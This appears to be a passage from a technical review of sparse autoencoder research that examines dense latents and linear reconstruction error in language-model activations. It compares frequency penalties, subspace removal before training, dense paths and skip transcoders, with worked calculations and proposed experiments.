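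Curved features are a less likely explanation for these layers. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, every feature is sparse, but some have several dimensions. Adding latents around a circular feature improves the reconstruction even though no feature was missing. If the nearest latent reconstructs each point, the same calculation as above applies, and an SAE that leaves 5% of the circle's variance unexplained has an error that is only 5% linear. Adding latents around a curve should therefore mainly lower the nonlinear error, whereas in the two middle layers the fall was in the linear error.

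### Shrinkage is not the main cause

Systematic shrinkage of the reconstructions does not fully explain the linear error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. If B only scaled x to correct for this, its prediction would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

The missing 10% may not be shrinkage. Even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original, because it lacks whatever the SAE has missed. If it leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, its length is √0.8, or about 89%, of the original's. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measured the bias directly with the γ score from the Gated SAE paper and found that Gemma Scope's SAEs scored close to the ideal value of 1.

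### What medical text adds

The same study offers a way to separate missing features from dense directions as sources of error. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text, which consisted of about 195,000 exam questions and similar examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, which Google trained on general text. An SAE trained on one subject can use its latents for that subject's rarer features, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

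The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance across all values of L0. O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the regressions on Gemma 2 9B, again excluding early tokens, and found that both the length of the error and the error vector were less predictable for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope. They conclude that much of the linear error in general SAEs comes from subject-specific features that those SAEs never learned.

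This is the best evidence that missing sparse features cause more of the linear error than dense directions do. The model still has to represent sentence position, word type and the confidence of its predictions when it processes medical text. If general signals like these caused most of the linear error, changing the SAE's training text should have made little difference.

The comparison has weaknesses. Gemma Scope's SAEs were reconstructing a narrow kind of text that was only a small part of their training data, so their dense latents may also have suited it less well. Medical questions in a uniform format may also activate fewer features per token. With the same L0, the medical SAEs could then use a lower threshold and represent weak dense directions that Gemma Scope's SAEs left out.

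The nonlinear error provides some reason to take that possibility seriously. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, even though their total error was lower. The linear error must therefore have fallen by more than the total did. Learning a missing sparse feature cleanly would remove linear error without adding any nonlinear error. Lowering the threshold for a dense direction has a different effect:

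| Standard deviation of the coefficient (threshold = 1) | Linear error, as a share of the direction's variance | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 19% |
| 1 | 4% | 16% |

As a weak direction rises above the threshold, its error shrinks and changes from almost entirely linear to mostly nonlinear. Error in the medical SAEs changed in the same two ways. A more ordinary explanation is that their new latents were imprecise and replaced missing features with a smaller, nonlinear error. O'Neill and colleagues trained every SAE on 49 million tokens, which is fewer than 50 tokens per latent for the largest dictionary of about a million latents. The result therefore supports missing features as the main source of linear error, but it does not show how much of the remaining error comes from dense directions.

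### The calculation that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how much SAE error lies in the subspace of dense latents or to have ranked error by density. Delisle and Tan came closest by separating the error along the first principal component from the rest, but that is only one direction.

The basic calculation is short. Let P project a vector onto the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of the dense latents. The share of the error in that subspace is

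(mean of ‖Pe‖²) / (mean of ‖e‖²)

In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the 100 to 125 dense latents would span a subspace of about 50 to 60 of the 2,304 dimensions if nearly all of them form antipodal pairs. An error spread evenly over all directions would have 2–3% of its squared length in that subspace. A much larger share would mean that the error is concentrated in dense directions, although it could still be small compared with the variance in those directions. One should therefore also calculate what fraction of the subspace's variance the SAE leaves unexplained.

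This version would miss the directions that matter most for linear error, the weak dense ones, because their latents fire too rarely to count as dense. A researcher could avoid this by taking the subspace from an SAE with a higher L0 and projecting the error of a sparser SAE onto it. Projecting the same error onto a control subspace, built from non-dense latents with similar variance, would show how much error falls in the dense subspace only because sparse features overlap with it.

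Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most dense latents point largely outside the top principal components, so those components are a poor substitute for this subspace. Even when two subspaces are nearly identical, the model's predictions can depend on one much more than the other. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues trained a small dense component alongside an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 24 dimensions it had learned multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the nearly identical top 24 principal components multiplied it by 2.8. A study should therefore test several subspaces and measure the effect on predictions as well as the size of the error.

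Another approach would not need dense latents at all. A researcher could look for the directions v along which the SAE leaves the largest share of variance unexplained, by maximising

(variance of v·e) / (variance of v·x)

and then check how the activation is distributed along each one. A useful measure is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and about 98 for a feature that is present with one fixed strength on 1% of tokens. If the worst-reconstructed directions had values near 3, the error would come from directions in use on most tokens. High values would point to rare features without a latent. A value near 3 could still come from many sparse features that overlap along the same direction, so this test would identify where dense variation causes error, but not whether the model uses that variation as a single feature. Gemma Scope already includes SAEs with several dictionary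 sizes and L0 values for the two middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, so neither calculation would require training a new one.

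## Suppressing dense latents, removing dense directions, or modelling them separately

Developers have tried several ways to handle dense directions, though it is still unclear how much error those directions cause. One is to penalise latents that fire too often. Another is to remove the dense directions from the activation before training and add them back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. A third is to give the autoencoder a separate path for the dense part and train it together with the latents. The last two methods reconstruct part of the activation using numbers that L0 doesn't count, so their error is hard to compare fairly with that of an ordinary SAE.

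### A penalty on frequent latents

If fᵢ is the density of latent i, an L0 penalty costs λ·Σfᵢ per token on average. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens costs the same as 100 latents that each fire on 0.1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind blamed this for the dense latents in JumpReLU SAEs, because nothing in the loss discourages a dense latent as long as it lowers the error enough. Their remedy, published in 2025, adds a term that grows with the square of the density. The penalty can be written as

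λ·Σ(fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀)

where f₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. Well below f₀ this is almost the ordinary L0 penalty, and well above it the squared term dominates. During training, each batch provides an estimate of the densities.

Penalising only the squares would be simpler, but Smith and colleagues rejected it. With M latents,

Σfᵢ² = M × (mean density² + variance of the densities)

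so at a fixed L0, the only way to lower this penalty is to make the densities more equal. That removes very rare latents as well as very frequent ones. The reason is clear from what a latent pays for firing on slightly more tokens, shown here as a multiple of λ for f₀ = 0.1:

| Density of the latent | L0 penalty | Squared term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
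| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

With the squared term alone, a rare latent can fire on extra tokens with almost no added penalty, so its threshold falls and it fires more often. Keeping the linear term prevents this.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried two values of f₀, chosen to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty largely eliminated these latents and barely changed the distribution of the others. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

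Suppressing dense latents raised the error a little, but this doesn't prove that the latents represented something real. The standard penalty directly optimises the trade-off between error and L0, so almost any other penalty should give a slightly worse trade-off.

The penalty seemed to help more with interpretability. Smith and colleagues had a language model explain each latent and then predict how strongly it would fire on new text. The unweighted average score across latents showed no clear pattern. When they weighted each latent by its density, SAEs with the new penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. Most SAEs scored worse as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty began to improve again at high L0, which Smith and colleagues couldn't explain.

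According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google then used the idea on a large scale, adding a frequency penalty to every model in that release. McDougall and colleagues combined it with a different main penalty, which grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target. With an aggressive setting, they eliminated every latent with a density above 0.1. The release has no matched SAEs without the frequency penalty, so it can't be used to measure how much that penalty worsens reconstruction.

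An L1 penalty might also remove dense latents. In a forum discussion, *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, a JumpReLU developer guessed that it would, but the team hadn't checked. The developer also reported that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave a worse trade-off between error and sparsity.

### What the penalty does to a dense direction

The penalty acts on latents but does not remove the direction they represent from the activation. In the earlier calculation for a single direction, with λ = 1 and a coefficient standard deviation of 1, each latent of the antipodal pair fired on 16% of tokens, and together they left 20% of the direction's variance unexplained.

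Adding the squared term with f₀ = 0.1 raises the penalty for firing to λ(1 + 2f/f₀), which raises the best threshold. As the threshold rises, the latents fire less and the penalty falls. They reach equilibrium at a threshold of about 1.5, where each latent fires on 6.5% of tokens and the pair leaves 49% of the variance unexplained. Neither latent would count as dense any more, but the error along the direction would more than double.

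The total error may rise much less. The pair now adds 0.13 to L0 instead of 0.32, so developers can lower λ and let other latents fire more often at the same total L0. A large dictionary also has few dense latents. Both would help explain why Smith and colleagues measured only a small increase in error.

Training can also lower the penalty by splitting a dense latent into several sparser ones. Suppose ten latents with nearly the same decoder vector replace one latent that fires on 16% of tokens, and each fires on a different tenth of those tokens. One might fire in legal texts, for example, and another in computer code. L0 and the reconstruction stay the same, but the squared term falls from 0.25λ to 0.025λ. Nine extra latents take up very little of the capacity of a dictionary of 131,000. The SAE only needs some property in the activation that it can use to divide the tokens.

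### The dispute over the penalty

Smith and colleagues warned that the penalty might split each uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, and that the same thing could be happening in Gated SAEs. They were also unsure whether developers should remove dense latents at all, since some might represent meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted. They hadn't tested the new SAEs on practical tasks such as steering a model.

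A commenter on the post suggested that dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable individually. Splitting them could move the dictionary further from the model's own features, even as its interpretability scores improved. The authors replied that this was quite plausible. They had shared the penalty as an idea for others to build on, and said they would probably have checked it further if they had been continuing their work on SAEs.

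The commenter also objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The usual sparsity loss at least relates to a well-defined quantity, the length of the shortest description of the activations, though the commenter doubted that this was the right thing to minimise. One author replied that ad hoc training methods have long worked well in machine learning, provided the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed in principle but didn't think automatic interpretability scores met that condition.

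The retraining experiment by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues strengthens the objection, because it links dense latents to a subspace of the activations. They say their results challenge ad hoc penalties on dense latents, and they recommend methods that can find non-sparse features. Rajamanoharan co-wrote this criticism and also worked on the original penalty and Gemma Scope 2, so the dispute isn't between two separate groups of researchers.

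An older and cruder experiment supports suppression. *Remove high-frequency features from 0_8192 layer 3*, a forum post, reports deleting all 2,041 latents with a density above 0.038 after training, instead of discouraging dense latents during training. This brought L0 just below 40. The pruned dictionary had a higher squared error than a larger dictionary with the same L0, but it recovered 77.9% of the model's loss, slightly more than the larger one and well above the 72% the experimenter had predicted.

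The experimenter took this to mean that frequent latents often reconstruct parts of the activation that the model doesn't use. That may be true of some, but it can't be true of all, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense directions that change the subject of Gemma's writing or its confidence. The two dictionaries also differed in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frequent latents.

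A researcher could test whether the frequency penalty splits dense latents or weakens them by training two SAEs that differ only in that penalty, and taking the dense subspace from the one trained without it. If the penalty splits dense latents, the SAE trained with it should have many rare latents with decoder vectors close to that subspace, and both SAEs should have about the same error within the subspace. If the penalty weakens them, the SAE trained with it should have higher error there.

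### Removing a subspace before training

Removing the dense part first avoids both outcomes. Let P project a vector onto the chosen subspace and μ be the mean activation. The SAE trains on the remainder, (x − μ) − P(x − μ), and the final reconstruction is

x̂ = μ + P(x − μ) + SAE output

The error within the subspace is then zero, as long as the SAE's output stays outside it. The simplest case is subtracting the mean, which involves no subspace. Restoring the mean requires only a fixed vector, whereas restoring the component in an r-dimensional subspace requires r new numbers for every token.

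The retraining experiment by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues can't show whether this lowers the error, because they reported only latent densities. An SAE with fewer dense latents could represent the rest of the activation just as badly as before.

Delisle and Tan did measure the error. They removed only the first principal component, trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the remainder, and then added the component back, a method they call a bypass. At the same k, this reduced error outside the first component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The reconstructions also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

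In Qwen, the standard SAE left 33.0% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, so the bypass would reduce this to about 22%. The total FVU would barely change in absolute terms, falling from about 0.037% to 0.025%.

### Why one direction can disturb the rest

Delisle and Tan also examined how SAEs represent the first component when it is left in. In five of the ten models they studied, no single latent points closely along it. All ten models have a group of 38 to 106 latents that each point only partly along it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles, and the parts of them that point in other directions can cancel out.

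For example, suppose two tiles have decoder vectors 0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u, where v is the first component's direction and u is a direction at right angles to it. To reconstruct the vector a·v, each tile needs a value of 2.5a. The u parts then cancel exactly, and the reconstruction is as good as one from a single latent along v. TopK limits the number of active latents but doesn't penalize large values, so as long as slots are available, the loss is no lower with the single latent.

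The cancellation is fragile, however. In Qwen, the first component holds 99.9% of the variance, so its coefficient is typically about 32 times as large as everything else in the activation. If one tile's value is wrong by 1%, the error is about 0.01 × 2.5 × 32 = 0.8 times the typical size of the rest. Squaring this gives roughly 60% of the variance outside the first component. This case is idealised, but it shows how a small error in modelling one huge direction can cause large errors in all the others. Small mistakes matter less in models where the first component is less dominant, which is consistent with the much smaller gains in those models.

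Tiles also distort judgements about which latents matter. A common measure of importance is how much the model's loss rises when one latent is set to zero. Zeroing a tile breaks the cancellation, so tiles score highly. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 highest-scoring latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different random seed. In affected models, the bypass raised the share of top-50 latents with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

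Researchers who only want a reliable ranking don't need to retrain, because leaving latents aligned with the first component out of the ranking worked as well. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK also helped, because tiles need larger values than a single aligned latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of recurring top-50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1%. Starting training with one latent along the first component was less successful. It reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one but raised the median error outside the component from 0.149 to 0.165.

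These results support removing one dominant direction, especially in a model like Qwen. They provide much less evidence about ordinary dense latents, because the first component in these models comes mainly from massive activations, and most of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B lie largely outside the top five components. Removing the subspace spanned by those latents would be a different experiment, involving many more directions with much less variance in each.

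When a dense subspace is removed from the SAE's input, the SAE no longer explains it. If the subspace contains signals for position or prediction confidence, researchers have to look for them by other means. This may be less of a loss than it seems. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that the dense subspace was stable across training runs while the individual latents were not, so the subspace may be a better object of study than the latents that span it.

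### Training a dense path with the latents

Removal requires choosing the subspace before the SAE exists. A separate path can learn it during training:

x̂ = b + Dz + U·Vᵀ(x − b)

Here Dz is the usual sparse sum. The r columns of V map the activation to r numbers, and U maps those numbers back to a vector. No threshold applies to these numbers, so the path can represent both signs of a direction, and small values as well as large ones. If U and V are equal and span a fixed subspace, and the latents are computed only from the part of the activation outside it, this is the same as removal.

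The idea is older than SAEs. Robust principal component analysis splits a table of data M into a low-rank table L and a table S with few nonzero entries. In video from a fixed camera, for example, L captures the still background and S the people walking through it. A standard version, from Candès and colleagues, minimises

‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

where ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values, which tends to grow with its rank, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S. The method therefore charges for both parts. Without the first term, L could simply equal M.

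In robust PCA, the sparse part has few nonzero coordinates. Dense-and-sparse coding, which Tasissa and colleagues studied, is closer to an SAE. It writes a signal as Ax + Bu, where x may be dense and u is sparse, so the sparse part is a weighted sum of a few columns of B. The decomposition is not unique if a few columns of B can combine to give something that A can also produce. The same would be true of an SAE whose dense path overlaps with its sparse features.

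Engels and colleagues' model of SAE error, a sparse sum plus Dense(x), has the same general form. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues likewise suggest setting aside some of an autoencoder's capacity for dense subspaces. Temporal feature analysis instead splits the activation into a slowly varying part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. A signal for the current topic would mostly belong to the predictable part, but a dense signal for the type of the current word often would not.

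Deng and colleagues trained a 24-dimensional component alongside an SAE, and it mattered far more to Gemma's predictions than the top 24 principal components did. This is a reason to learn the subspace together with the latents instead of taking it from PCA, but it doesn't show whether 24 more active latents would have reduced the error as much.

### Evidence from skip transcoders

The clearest numbers on dense paths come from transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to them:

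prediction = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

W_skip is a full matrix, so the skip path can compute any linear function of the input. W_skip is initialized to zero, and b₂ to the block's average output. The resulting model is called a skip transcoder.

Pythia-160M is the only model for which they report transcoders both with and without the path. They inserted each one, with 32,768 latents, into the model and measured the rise in next-token loss:

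| Active latents (k) | SAE on the block's output | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

The linear path removed about 40% of the damage at k = 32 and about 60% at k = 64. The 60% figure is less trustworthy, because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, which suggests a noisy or poor training run. Explanations of the latents were 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate with the path, so adding it didn't make the latents harder to interpret.

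In other models, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders only with SAEs. Loss rose by 1.60% with SAEs and 0.53% with skip transcoders in Gemma 2 2B, by 1.50% and 1.00% in Llama 3.2 1B, and by 0.49% and 0.43% in Pythia-410M. These differences reflect both the linear path and the switch from an SAE to a transcoder. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) nevertheless took the results as sufficient reason to emphasise skip transcoders in its experiments.

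McDougall and colleagues confirmed the benefit on Gemma 3, where linear paths lowered the FVU of both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders at a given L0. In an example with the 1-billion-parameter model, linear paths also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on a prediction, though part of that reduction may reflect influence that moved into the linear path. Google released transcoders with and without the path, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

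Paulo and colleagues believe the linear skip path means the latents don't have to approximate the linear part of the feed-forward block. If dense latents had been approximating that part, adding the path should have made them rarer. But the distributions of latent densities in SAEs and skip transcoders showed no significant differences. This result doesn't support the idea that a linear path automatically replaces dense latents, but it is weak evidence because SAEs and skip transcoders are trained to do different things. A comparison with plain transcoders would be more informative.

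The result doesn't carry over directly to SAEs either. A feed-forward block is nonlinear, so no matrix can reproduce it exactly. An SAE only has to reproduce its input, which a full matrix could do perfectly by becoming the identity, leaving the latents with nothing to learn. Paulo and colleagues mention that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns a skip transcoder into a model of the residual stream. Most of that model's reconstruction would be a copy of the input, so its error would mean something quite different from an SAE's.

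In an SAE, the path must therefore have a limited rank, and the question is how many directions it should get.

### Charging for the dense path

Adding a path that isn't counted in L0 cannot raise the best achievable error, because training could always set the path to zero. The path would lower the error even if the activations contained no dense features. On pure noise spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions, a rank-25 path removes about 1% of the variance (25/2,304). On real activations, it can capture high-variance directions and remove much more, even if all that variance comes from overlapping sparse features. A lower error at the same L0 is therefore expected, and the useful comparison is with other uses of the same resources.

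Parameter count is a poor measure of those resources. In Gemma 2 2B, the full skip matrix has 5.3 million entries, less than 1% of the 604 million encoder and decoder weights in a dictionary of 131,072 latents. But the skip path reads 2,304 dimensions on every token, while the transcoder has only 32 active latents. Counting each of those dimensions as an active latent would greatly overstate the resources the path uses.

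A limited-rank example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an activation has 25 dense directions whose coefficients are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that λ = 1. An SAE can represent them with 25 antipodal pairs, which add 7.9 to L0 and leave a squared error of 5.0, for a total loss of 12.9. A rank-25 path leaves no error but uses 25 numbers on every token.

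The path is clearly better than the pairs if the sparsity penalty ignores those numbers, but worse if each number is penalized like an active latent, since the path then counts as 25 active latents. In that case, the path is worse at any standard deviation, because a pair can stay inactive on tokens where the coefficient is too small to justify the penalty λ.

Description length is a less arbitrary measure, since it counts the bits needed to write down the code for each token. Suppose every value takes 8 bits. The code must also identify each active latent among the 131,072 available, which takes about 12.5 bits per active latent when 60 are active per token. A number from the dense path needs no label, because it is always present and in the same place. It takes 8 bits, compared with 20.5 for an active latent, so it counts as 0.39 of one. The whole path then counts as 9.8 active latents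 and does better than the pairs.

The advantage depends on the code, though. An efficient code would give shorter labels to latents that fire often. For each pair it would need only about 1.2 bits per token to record whether the positive latent, the negative one or neither is active. The total cost of the pairs then falls from 12.9 to 9.6, about the same as the path:

| How the comparison charges for each number | Dense path | 25 antipodal pairs |
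|---|---|---|
| The path's numbers are free | 0 | 12.9 |
| Same as an active latent | 25 | 12.9 |
| In bits, with labels of equal length | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| In bits, with shorter labels for frequent latents | 9.8 | 9.6 |

On the same activations, either design can thus do much better than the other, or the two can be level. Stronger dense directions shift the comparison towards the path and away from the pairs. With a standard deviation of 2, 25 pairs add 18.5 to the loss under the L0 penalty, compared with only 5.7 at a standard deviation of 0.5.

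Delisle and Tan's bypass adds only one number per token, so counting it against the SAE's sparsity budget would hardly matter. If the SAE had one fewer than its 64 active latents to compensate, the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 suggests that its error would rise by about a quarter of a percent. That can't explain a 33.9% improvement in Qwen, though it would account for a noticeable part of the smallest gain, 0.8%.

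The dense latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B add at least 10 to L0 and span roughly 50 to 60 dimensions. Removing that subspace would therefore lower L0 by at least 10 but require 50 to 60 extra numbers per token. Removal would almost certainly come out ahead if those numbers were not counted, but almost certainly behind if they were counted as active latents, since they would take up most of an L0 of 60.

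A dense path can only be worthwhile for a limited set of directions. When Delisle and Tan compared their standard SAEs with PCA, using 64 numbers per token for both, the SAEs better reconstructed the variance outside the first component.

Interpretability scores need a similar correction. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme SAE in which most latents detect specific two-token phrases and the few others reconstruct everything else. The average latent would look highly interpretable, even though the uninterpretable ones did nearly all the reconstruction. An SAE with a large dense path could get a good score in the same way. Weighting latents by density reveals the problem in an ordinary SAE, but a dense path isn't a latent, so researchers would have to include it in the score separately.

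A fair test would train standard SAEs at several values of k and SAEs with dense paths at several combinations of k and rank, all on the same activations. It would report the error and the damage to predictions for each, so that readers could decide how to count the dense path's rank against k. It should also include a control path of equal rank, fixed to directions that hold as much variance as the dense subspace but contain few dense latents. If the control lowered the error by as much, the benefit would come from the extra numbers rather than from modelling dense directions separately.
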